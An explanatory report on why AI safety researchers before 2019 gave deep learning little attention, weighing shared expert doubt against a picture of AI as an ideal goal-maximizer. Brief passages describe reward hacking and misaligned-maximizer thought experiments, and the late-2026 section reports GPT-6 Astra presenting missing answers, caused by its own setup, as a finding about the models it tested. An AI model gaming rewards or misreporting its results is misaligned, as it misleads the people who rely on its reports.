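# Reasonable doubt before 2019 that deep learning would lead to general AI

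## Deep learning and AI safety research in the 2010s

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) by training neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, on large amounts of data. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s use it, but during the 2010s many AI experts doubted that it would lead to general AI (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some of the people most worried about general AI, who worked to prevent harm from it, gave deep learning little attention. People disagree about why. One explanation is that these researchers shared the experts' doubt, which may have been reasonable at the time. Another is that they focused on other questions because they pictured advanced AI as an ideal agent pursuing a goal.

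### How a neural network works

Each unit in a neural network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A unit with two inputs x₁ and x₂ puts out f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is the constant, and f is the function. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network is called "deep" simply because it has many layers. In a network that labels photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of every pixel and the last gives a score to each possible label.

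A neural network's weights start as random numbers, and training corrects them a little at a time. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

The simplest example of training a network uses a single weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 3. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is off by 2, so the squared error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. Because the slope is negative, raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8 and the squared error drops to 1.44. A real network has millions or billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation finds the slopes for all of them together, working backward from the last layer to the first.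 The computer repeats this process over many small batches of examples until the error stops falling. Engineers then test the network on examples not used in training.

Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but not the rules by which the finished network reaches its answers. Those rules are somewhere in the weights, which are stored as a very long table of numbers. The method is much the same for a thousand weights as for a billion, provided there is enough data and computing time. Researchers use the term "scaling" for improving a network mainly by using more data, computation and units, with little change in design.

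### From 2006 to 2019

In the early 2000s neural networks were out of fashion. Their main rival was the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest margin on either side. Its appeal was partly mathematical. *Introduction to deep learning* (Shiloh-Perl and Giryes, 2020) explains that training one is a convex optimization problem with a clear interpretation. Convexity means that the search for the lowest error cannot get stuck at a solution that is worse than the best one. Neural network training had no such guarantee. According to *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), deep networks also needed more computation than the hardware of the time could supply for practical uses, while support vector machines and related methods did about as well in various applications with far less computation.

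Even when other methods had mostly overtaken neural networks, the networks kept winning in several areas, according to Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). In 2003, for instance, a convolutional network (a design that applies the same small filters all over an image) set a record of 0.4 percent error on a standard test of reading handwritten digits. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published a method for training a deep network one layer at a time, which eased an old difficulty in getting such networks to train at all.

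Opinion shifted in 2012 with ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network with eight layers and about 60 million weights, which they had trained for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. Programs could make five guesses for each photograph. The Toronto network's guesses were all wrong for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. In 2015 a much deeper network won with an error rate below 4 percent.

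Little of this was new in principle. *Deep Nets* (2018), a critical review of what such networks had done for computer vision, counts three waves of enthusiasm for neural networks and traces almost all the basic ideas behind many of the then-current successes to the second, which followed the disappointments of classic AI in the 1980s. The main change since then was the increase in data and computing power. An optimist could conclude that neural networks had only needed bigger machines. But they had already come into favour and gone out again twice, and other approaches to AI had also over-promised, so a sceptic had some reason to expect a third disappointment.

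In December 2013 DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, showed that a network could learn to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying to increase a reward instead of copying right answers. A 2015 paper in *Nature* extended the work to 49 games, with the same design and training choices for all of them. The system reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on more than half of the games. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. DeepMind wrote in its paper on the system that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. AlphaGo combined networks that suggested moves and judged positions with a search procedure, designed by hand, that looked ahead through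 possible continuations, so a reader could credit the result to deep learning or to the combination.

In June 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design for machine translation. For each word in a passage, a transformer calculates how relevant every other word is and combines information from those words accordingly. Because it processes all the words of a training passage at once, rather than one after another like earlier designs, large networks became far easier to train on large amounts of text. OpenAI, a laboratory founded at the end of 2015, used the design in June 2018 for GPT-1, a network of 117 million weights trained to predict the next word in thousands of unpublished books. The laboratory then trained it briefly on each of twelve language tasks, and it beat the best earlier results on nine. In October Google followed with BERT, which had up to 340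 million weights, learned by filling in hidden words, and set records on eleven tasks.

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on the text of about eight million web pages. It wrote coherent paragraphs, and it could answer questions, translate and summarize to some degree, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. These abilities were often slight. By OpenAI's measurements, its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 still differed from earlier evidence because one network had picked up several skills by learning to predict text, and it did better at them than smaller versions did. AlphaGo played only Go, and DeepMind had trained a separate network for each Atari game. Within a year, OpenAI researchers also published scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's error to its size, data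 and computation. Anyone who doubted deep learning after February 2019 had to account for these results, so this report considers only doubt before then.

### The safety researchers and what they passed over

Before 2019, few people worked on preventing harm from future, highly capable AI. The oldest of their organisations was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. For much of the 2010s its main programme was agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should decide, learn and reason about itself. A typical problem, which could be studied without training a neural network, was how such an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

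The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its staff wrote more about strategy, forecasting and ethics than about engineering. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI safety to a wide audience. In it, he considered several possible routes to machines more intelligent than people, including copying a human brain in detail into software, and did not single out deep learning as the most likely.

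Small safety teams that worked with neural networks formed inside DeepMind and OpenAI from about 2016. In June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out safety questions that could be studied on existing machine learning systems, such as how to stop a program from getting its reward without doing the task as intended. A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind jointly showed how to train a network on human judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Companies later used a later version of this method to make chatbots helpful.

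Critics accuse safety researchers of neglecting this hands-on work. For most of the decade, few of them ran experiments on neural networks, studied what trained networks compute internally, or asked how the choice of reward and data shapes a network's behaviour. The criticism applies most to MIRI and to the years before 2016, and hardly at all to the teams at the companies. The claim that safety researchers ignored deep learning is therefore roughly fair for the older half of the field, but too strong for the field as a whole.

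### Three doubts under one name

To say that someone "discounted" deep learning can mean at least three things, and arguments about the period often slide between them.

A researcher who doubted the timing in 2015 might have thought that ever larger networks would one day do everything a person can do, but not until the 2070s. One who doubted sufficiency might have thought that no network, however large, would reason reliably until someone joined it to a system of explicit rules and symbols. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic, expressed this attitude in 2018. *Deep Learning in Science* quotes his description of deep learning, as people mainly used it, as "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns". He thought it a perfectly good technique for that purpose. Someone who doubted safety could have expected an enormous network to reach general AI by 2030 and still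 have refused to build one, because nobody would be able to tell what it was aiming at.

The same person could hold all three doubts to different degrees, but each requires different evidence. A survey of when experts expect machines to match people measures doubt about timing. It doesn't establish what kind of machine they had in mind, so a late date is weak evidence that they thought deep learning was insufficient.

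Doubts about deep learning's timing, sufficiency and safety give different reasons for not studying it. If deep learning was sixty years from producing general AI, that might be a reason to put off studying neural networks, but hardly a reason to think another subject more relevant. Doubt that deep learning would be sufficient gives a better reason to study something else, though much depends on whether the researcher expected other methods to replace deep learning or to be combined with it. If they were combined, as search and deep learning were in AlphaGo, neural networks would still be part of the finished system and somebody would still need to understand them. A researcher who avoided deep learning because they doubted its safety was not underrating its potential. Whether such distrust is a reason to avoid a method or to study it harder is a separate question, which becomes pressing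 if other people are going to use the method anyway.

### Where deep learning stands in late 2026

Deep learning has since gone a long way toward general AI, but unevenly. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the following day. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it working with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification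 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. In software, OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can install programs, test them and fix what goes wrong on the screen, and reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Ordinary professional work has gone less well. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8 percent of freelance projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best system when the test first appeared. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own working week, and none met the standard it sets for its employees, as Hong (2026) reported in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. In an October round with slightly older models, the two best satisfied 65 percent of the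 grading points on average and did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In one pilot experiment GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work in, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

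## Two explanations of why safety researchers came late to deep learning

One explanation for safety researchers' neglect of deep learning is that they shared the doubt that it would lead to general AI. The other is that they pictured advanced AI as an ideal agent, which made the workings of neural networks look like a detail. Better forecasts would have corrected the neglect if doubt was the cause, but would have changed little if the cause was this picture of AI.

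### The case for shared doubt

In November 2023, Yarrow Bouchard posted *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* on LessWrong, the forum on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky had sharply criticized neural networks in 2008, but in a 2023 talk he expected companies to keep scaling them until they produced something smarter than humanity. Bouchard asked when he had changed his mind and why.

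The fullest defence came from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist known for arguing in 2020 that scaling might be enough for general AI. By Gwern's account, Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work. His main objection was that nobody could see how they reached their answers, so it would be extremely hard to make them safe enough to trust with great power. Gwern says Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as did Gwern himself and nearly everyone else on the forum who had looked at neural networks. The networks "seemed like they were a colossally long way away". In 2008 even Jürgen Schmidhuber, a tireless promoter of his laboratory's work, had little better to show than a win in a handwritten digit recognition contest.

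Gwern was interested in neural networks anyway, because he reasoned that the human brain is a neural network, so some neural network must be capable of general intelligence. He still thinks this is obviously correct. But the argument doesn't include a date, so someone could have fully accepted it in 2008 and still expected nothing to come of it in their lifetime. Gwern allows one exception, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, but thinks even Legg was right partly for the wrong reasons.

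Gwern also points to Google Brain, Google's own deep learning group, and Facebook's AI laboratory. Both had the specialists, the computers and a commercial motive to find out what worked. He thinks they too failed to see how much scale would help, and that this hurt them later. If people whose careers depended on neural networks underrated them, it is hard to blame philosophers in Oxford or mathematicians in Berkeley for doing the same.

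This is a good but incomplete defence of what people thought in 2008. Another reader recalled a 2007 lecture at Google in which Geoffrey Hinton showed a network that learned to recognize handwriting mostly from unlabelled examples, and remembered it as the first real leap in the technology for decades. The defence is much weaker for 2015. The ImageNet and Atari results had appeared by then, so what neural networks couldn't do in 2008 was no longer a reason to doubt them. To excuse the later years, someone would have to show that informed people still had doubts after those results, and had grounds for them.

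Gwern's answer also conflates doubt about timing with doubt about safety. Yudkowsky could have become more optimistic about neural networks' prospects and still avoided them because they were too opaque. So although Gwern's answer is the best-known statement of the epistemic explanation, one of the main reasons it gives for Yudkowsky, its most prominent case, is opacity rather than doubt about whether or when deep learning would work.

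### The case for a misleading picture

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave a version of the framing explanation in a series of posts in 2022. Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, where he had chosen to work on deep learning while most of the safety community focused on reinforcement learning.

Their argument starts from the history of computer vision. In the 1980s researchers treated vision as a branch of applied mathematics, using geometry, probability and control theory. Many of them were extremely able, but after years of work their programs still could not recognize objects reliably. That became possible with large collections of images, fast computers and deep learning. Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that a research community cannot choose its favourite method and expect it to solve the problem. It would be a mistake, for example, to start building a mail-delivery robot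 by working on differential geometry.

They thought that much safety research had gone wrong in the same way, by betting that general AI would be best represented as "a mathematical object rather than a complex system". A complex system has so many interacting parts that nobody can work out its behaviour by studying them one at a time. They counted trained neural networks as complex systems, like brains and companies. They also suggested that people who are good at mathematics have a motive to believe that theory is important, and tend to search where their mathematics can help them.

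That explains why someone might prefer theory, but not how their picture of AI could determine which problems looked important. Quintin Pope gives an example of the latter in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training a machine to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and gestures, and then rewarding a more intelligent machine for human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that the machine would fill the universe with microscopic smiling faces.

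The objection holds if training with a reward produces an agent that tries to maximize whatever the reward measures. Anyone who believes this will think the hard question is which goal to write down, since a very powerful agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal would cause a disaster. Experiments on the networks of 2014 would seem irrelevant, because those networks were far too weak to cause one.

Pope thinks the premise is false. He argues that a reward strengthens the patterns of thought that led up to it, so a system's goals depend on which rewards it received and what it was inclined to think when each one came. He gives the example of language models, which are very good at predicting text but show no sign of wanting their text to be easy to predict. If he is right, the hard question is how training shapes a network, and the way to answer it is to train networks and examine them. Pope doubts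 that Hibbard's plan would have worked, but he says Yudkowsky's objection doesn't refute it, because the objection rests on beliefs about powerful minds that nobody had tested.

The framing explanation adds that two researchers could agree exactly on when deep learning would produce general AI and still spend their careers on different problems, one on goals and the other on training. A survey of forecasts could not detect this difference.

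Pope's broader complaint is that experienced pessimists often rely on "wrong frameworks that rule out useful research directions". But the framework he blames most directly is classical statistical learning theory, which has nothing to do with ideal agents. It implies that a network with far more weights than it needs should memorize its training examples and fail on new ones. Pope places Yudkowsky with the theorists who doubted deep learning on such grounds. A safety researcher sharing a doubt with mainstream experts fits the epistemic explanation at least as well as the one Pope is arguing for.

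Better evidence for the framing explanation comes from safety researchers who already accepted deep learning. Hendrycks and Woodside say that until shortly before they wrote, the safety community spent a very large fraction of its effort on reinforcement learning. Other researchers encouraged people working on deep learning safety to use reinforcement learning environments, arguing that this setting was "strictly more general". That is formally true, since labelling a photograph can be described as an agent taking an action and receiving a reward. But most of the machine learning field was then working on images and text, without agents. If doubt about neural networks had been the only obstacle, safety researchers who accepted neural networks should have spread across the field much as everyone else did.

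A reader of the posts offered another, more ordinary explanation. After AlphaGo, many people in AI expected progress to come from combining neural networks with reinforcement learning, because a program could practise in cheap simulations instead of relying on costly human labels. OpenAI worked almost entirely on reinforcement learning at first. Safety researchers who simply followed the leading laboratories would also have focused on reinforcement learning, even without a theory of ideal agents.

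Hendrycks and Woodside also concede that they find it very hard to imagine someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s developing a technique that was still useful in 2022, because deep learning replaced most of what came before it. Data sets might have remained useful. More safety researchers in 2009 would also have meant more professors of the subject in 2022, with students of their own. Their account implies that the opportunity missed before 2012 was mostly to build up the field.

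### The reply that the theory covers any design

Before most of their critics wrote, safety theorists had already answered that they assumed no particular kind of machine. In 2014 Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, accused them of basing their thought experiments on one type of AI design. Kaj Sotala, in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), recalls that he didn't understand the criticism at first, because he had written for MIRI and knew that he and his colleagues weren't assuming any particular design.

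After long discussion, Sotala decided that Loosemore's argument had merit. The disputed thought experiment describes a machine that is told to make people happy and responds by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Sotala asks the reader to imagine how such a machine would have come into use. Its programmers would have tested it on harder and harder requests, such as moving a red block onto a green one, writing a sonnet, or discussing whether a different phrase would suit the first line. Each request requires some understanding of what the programmer means. A machine that ignored enough context to choose the dopamine drip would have failed these tests long before anyone put it in charge of human happiness.

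Sotala agreed that many of the standard examples were misleading in this way. He also gave up the strongest claim that he and MIRI had made, that getting a machine to care about human values is so difficult that humanity's brightest minds would very probably fail even with the utmost care. One reason was that a program trained on a fairly simple task, such as judging whether English sentences were valid, had turned out to learn a lot about the regularities of the world, which suggested that human concepts might not be so hard to learn. He kept a weaker claim, that values are harder to learn than most other concepts, and gave several reasons why it might be true. That a result about one kind of learning program changed his mind this much suggests that his earlier view had depended more on how machines learn than he had realized.

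In the comments on Sotala's post, a reader named Vadim fully defended the theoretical programme. He argued that aircraft engineers can learn from a crash, but humanity would not survive a single superintelligent machine that went wrong. Developers therefore could not rely on trial and error, and only a rigorous mathematical theory of things like "intelligence" and "values" could give enough confidence in advance. He thought testing could not provide that confidence. A program that mislabels one dog photograph in a thousand is good enough as long as the photographs stay much the same, but a powerful machine changes the world as it acts, and so keeps moving into situations its training never covered. Vadim also thought it too early to say what future AI would be built from, despite the current hype about neural networks.

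MIRI has continued to argue at this level of generality. Its *AGI Ruin* says that "in principle" intelligence can serve any compact goal, which is a claim about intelligence however it is produced.

The reply fully answers one accusation, that MIRI studied the wrong machine because it expected programmers to write general AI by hand. The theory was never about a particular machine, just as physicists can put an upper limit on the efficiency of every heat engine without asking whether it burns coal or petrol.

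Pope's accusation is different, though. He thinks the way a system learns determines whether it becomes a maximizer at all. Replying that the theory holds for any design only restates the claim he disputes, that the way a system learns makes no difference to the important conclusions.

Evidence could turn it into an answer. The law about heat engines is convincing because people have checked it on many engines. A theory of every powerful mind should make predictions that can be checked on weak ones, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* faults Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on a 2025 book, for offering no such evidence about AIs trained with current methods. Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, complains that the book never explains why MIRI's outlook is still relevant "in a world where we know so much more about AI". Vaniver (2025), in a LessWrong post about the review, also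 titled *More Was Possible*, was torn over whether the criticism was sensible. In any case, a book from 2025 is poor evidence of what MIRI's researchers could have tested in 2013, when there was much less to test a theory on.

Vadim remarked that it was too early to know the building blocks. Someone who really has no idea which design will win has a good reason to look for results that apply to all of them, which critics of the reply "our theory covers any design" tend to overlook. The reply can be a sign of doubt as much as a sign of framing. But doubt doesn't explain why the general results should concern an ideal maximizer rather than, say, how learning systems in general behave outside their training data. A general theory also usually needs particular facts to be usable. Vadim compared AI safety to safety in construction, where engineers work from a theory of stresses but also have to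 know how strong the steel is.

### What would make the doubt reasonable

A belief is reasonable if it fits the evidence a person had, or could easily have got, when they held it. Psychologists have measured how hard it is to judge this afterwards.

In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He asked them to judge from the passage how probable each of four endings had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. He told one group nothing about the outcome and told each of the other groups that one of the four had happened. On average, the group told nothing gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while the group told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the figure rose from 21 percent to 38 percent among those told that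 the Gurkhas had won.

This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. In later experiments, Fischhoff told people how an event had ended, then asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, or to estimate how others who didn't know it had answered. Both groups overestimated how likely the ending would have seemed. A reader in 2026 who feels that anyone could have seen deep learning coming in 2013 is likewise using knowledge of the outcome to judge what people without it could have predicted.

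Outcome bias is the related mistake of rating a decision by how it turned out, even when one knows everything the person deciding knew. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had students judge decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. A 92 percent chance of about fifteen more years averages 13.8 years, compared with ten without the operation, so on length of life alone it was a sensible gamble. Across cases like this, the students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the patient did well than when he died. The students whom Baron and Hershey asked said that the outcome should not count.

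The success of deep learning is therefore weaker evidence about its doubters than it seems. Suppose that in 2015 one person had a credence of 0.1 that deep learning would lead to general AI by 2035, and another had a credence of 0.6. If it does, that counts in favour of the second person's judgement, because they thought it six times as probable, but somebody who had picked 0.6 at random would get the same credit. To learn who reasoned well, one has to look at their reasons.

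Hindsight affects both explanations. Hendrycks, Woodside and Pope wrote after deep learning had succeeded, when any research that ignored it was bound to look misguided. Gwern was recalling the mood of 2008 fifteen years later, and defending a group that included himself. What people wrote at the time is better evidence. In the same October 2015 discussion under Sotala's post, a commenter said that MIRI favoured loading values into a machine in advance because this allowed proofs of correctness, whereas real AI systems were already "trained rather than programmed". It is only a comment, but it shows that someone could make the framing criticism before AlphaGo.

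Even if doubts about deep learning leading to general AI were reasonable, they may not be why safety researchers came late to it. Whether the doubts were common, whether they were well supported, and whether they caused the delay are separate questions.

Surveys can measure how common the doubt was, but they can't show that it was well supported, because experts influence one another and have interests of their own. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that researchers who can't afford large experiments have a reason to think scale unimportant. Researchers who have done no good work in deep learning have a reason to hope that something will replace it, while those at the leading laboratories have a reason to hope that it won't be replaced. If a hundred experts share a doubt for such reasons, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. Safety researchers could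 still sensibly give the experts' views some weight, especially on technical questions they hadn't studied themselves.

Causes are harder to establish. Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, had meant to say that some dramatic belief about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He had examples, but realized he wasn't at all sure he could defend the claim that these beliefs were behind the work. The same caution applies here. Suppose a researcher in agent foundations in 2014 had a credence of 0.05 that deep learning would produce general AI by 2030. If they would have done the same research with a credence of 0.5, their doubt was not the reason for their choice, even if it was sincere and well founded.

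### What each explanation predicts

Nobody can rerun 2014 with different credences. The two explanations do lead one to expect different things in what researchers wrote and did.

| | If doubt was the cause | If the picture of an ideal agent was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons they gave before 2019 | Neural networks are far from general AI or lack something essential, and this is why they work on other things | Any ideal agent would face these problems; neural networks come up rarely, or as a detail |
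| When they changed course | Soon after results that moved other experts, and in step with their own forecasts | Well after their own forecasts had changed, or only once they gave up the picture |
| Who turned to deep learning first | Those who expected most from it, theorists of ideal agents included | Those with little attachment to the theory of ideal agents, whatever they expected from deep learning |

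Researchers' stated reasons are the most direct evidence, but when they stated none, their reasons are hard to infer. A researcher who thought neural networks hopeless and one who thought them irrelevant might both leave them out of a research plan. Avoiding neural networks because they were opaque fits neither explanation, and if researchers gave that reason most often, both explanations are weakened. People also tend to give the reasons that sound best to their readers, so a reason given in private notes or in an argument with colleagues is better evidence than one in a fundraising appeal.

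Researchers can also change course late for innocent reasons. Hendrycks and Woodside observe that most of the leading machine learning researchers of the previous era did not become leaders in deep learning, because their skill in proofs and optimization was of little use in a field that depended heavily on a feel for experiments. A mathematician at MIRI who decided in 2016 that neural networks were the future would have faced the same obstacle. The most informative case would be someone who publicly raised their estimate of deep learning's prospects, kept their old research plan, and explained why.

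Among those who moved to deep learning early, Legg does not fit the framing explanation well. He wrote his doctoral thesis on a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, yet that picture did not stop him from helping to found a company that trained neural networks. The safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI also started early, but they are a weaker test. Their members tended to expect a lot from deep learning and also worked beside the people building it, and either could explain the early start. Researchers outside the companies who expected just as much are a better test, because they had to decide for themselves whether neural networks were worth studying.

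## The few who expected scaling to work, and the evidence they had

A few people expected larger networks and faster computers to lead to general AI, and some of them published forecasts long before GPT-2. Nearly everything they relied on was public, so whether the majority's doubt was reasonable depends partly on how good the minority's reasons were. Some had careful measurements, while others had little more than an analogy with the brain.

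### Forecasts from computing power

The oldest argument was about hardware, with hardly any mention of neural networks. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He started with the retina because it detects edges and movement, as robot vision programs also do. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, and a program needed roughly 100 instructions for each one, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. He then scaled this up by the size of the brain, which is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, to get 100 trillion instructions per second. By extending the long fall in the price of computing, Moravec concluded that home computers would reach that figure before 2030.

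In 1998, Moravec argued that AI had little to show for decades of faster computers because AI researchers hadn't been using them. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but as budgets shrank and laboratories multiplied, a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second. After 1990, the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, and they began to read print, recognize speech and drive on roads. He also noticed that learning replaced hand-written rules as computing power grew. Reading programs in the late 1980s relied on detectors that engineers had built for parts of letters, while the best ones a decade later learned everything from examples.

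*A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) includes two relevant recollections. Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google, said in 2021 that he and other Berkeley students had built a neural network after hearing Hinton speak in about 1981. It learned a toy logic problem, but on the first real problem it ran for two days without settling on an answer, and they gave up. Norvig guessed that a modern computer would have finished in five seconds. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, said in 1981 that he had dropped the idea of large random networks decades earlier, partly because he couldn't afford the thousands or millions of artificial neurons they might need. But in 1981 researchers could not tell whether a network had failed because it lacked computing power or because the idea was bad, and Norvig could tell only afterwards.

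Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled raising it from one trillion operations per second in the 1970s to ten trillion in the 1980s and a hundred trillion in the 1990s. But if computing power doubles every year or two, a hundredfold error changes the predicted date of brain-equivalent hardware by only seven to thirteen years. His hardware forecast was also about right. A graphics card that Nvidia began selling in 2022 for $1,600 does roughly 80 trillion calculations a second.

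The weak step in Moravec's argument was from hardware to intelligence. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Anyone who agreed with McCarthy could accept all of Moravec's numbers and still not expect general AI in the 2020s. The argument was also of limited use to someone choosing a research topic, because it gave a date but not the kind of program that would run on the machine.

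Shane Legg took the same approach further. At the end of 2009, shortly before he co-founded DeepMind, he expected human-level AI in about 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 2018 to 2036, according to the blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009). His own year-end post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, starts from a graph of the fastest computers of the previous fifty years. He expected machines that do 10¹⁸ calculations per second to be commonplace by 2020, but the first to pass that speed on the official ranking did so in 2022.

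On the last day of 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged and added one that people could check sooner. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. By the end of 2019 different networks could do each of these things, but no single system did them all. Legg has since told TIME that he first made his prediction for 2028 more than two decades before the interview. That date depends on his memory, but his statements from 2009 and 2011 are on record. Even these later statements put general AI decades sooner than most experts did in surveys.

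### Believers in the laboratories

After the ImageNet result of 2012, a new group of optimists had seen networks improve. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build the winning network, said in a conference talk in December 2014 that a very large network trained on enough examples was bound to succeed. He argued, roughly, that a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second and people recognize a face or a word in about a tenth of a second, so the brain can take only about ten steps in a row to do it. A network with ten layers also takes ten steps, so he concluded that if it is big enough, some setting of its weights should do the same job, and training on enough examples should find that setting.

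This was a good argument, but it covered only what a person can do in a tenth of a second. It gave no reason to think that a network could plan a journey or prove a theorem, so someone could agree with all of it and still doubt that deep learning was sufficient for general AI. Sutskever's public position later became much broader. In November 2018, as chief scientist of OpenAI, he reviewed six years of progress at another conference and concluded that people should take the possibility of near-term general AI seriously.

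Dario Amodei, who led safety research at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has described in interviews an internal document from about 2017 that he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. It held that clever methods matter much less than a few basic factors, chiefly computing power, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training and a goal that still works at large scale. The hypothesis has held up well, but nobody outside the company could read the document at the time. It is evidence that an informed person could reach this view by 2017, but it doesn't help establish what a researcher in Oxford or Berkeley should have known.

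In 2009 a professor told one student about deep learning and added the conventional wisdom that it didn't work. In late 2012 the student took Hinton's free online course, which explained why networks that learn their own features of the data, and build complicated features out of simple ones, were beating programs that used features designed by people. Hinton also showed a network that wrote text one character at a time. The text rambled, but the network made up plausible new words. The student recalls that, in a single afternoon, their estimate of how far away general AI was fell from perhaps a century to a couple of decades.

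The student, who already worried that AI might replace humanity, joined Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal in 2013 and began arguing with colleagues about the danger. The remembered estimate is weak evidence, but the move to Montreal is a fact. So at least one person outside the companies concluded from public material that deep learning might produce general AI, and went to study it because of the risk. The experts in Montreal weren't persuaded. The student remembers Bengio objecting that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent, which is also a fair objection to Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina.

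OpenAI made its case public in May 2018 with *AI and compute*, an analysis by Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a more than 300,000-fold increase. The usual two-year doubling of computer power would have given a sevenfold increase. Most of the growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

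The text under the main chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, is more cautious than its reputation. OpenAI wrote that more computation "seems to lead predictably to better performance" in many existing areas, but also that massive computation sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of existing algorithms. It argued only that people shouldn't be confident the trend would stop soon, since the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and the world was spending a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It also listed important results that needed very little computation, including the transformer, which took about a twenty-thousandth of the computation DeepMind used for AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero.

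The chart showed how much compute researchers were using, and a sceptic could fairly object that it didn't measure their results. Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. Carey was right about the trend. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the old rate would have produced about ten doublings. Scaling continued to improve results anyway, so the believers turned out to need far less growth in compute than they had advertised.

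### Two measurements from 2017

The best evidence for scaling before 2019 came from two papers that measured how much networks gain from more data.

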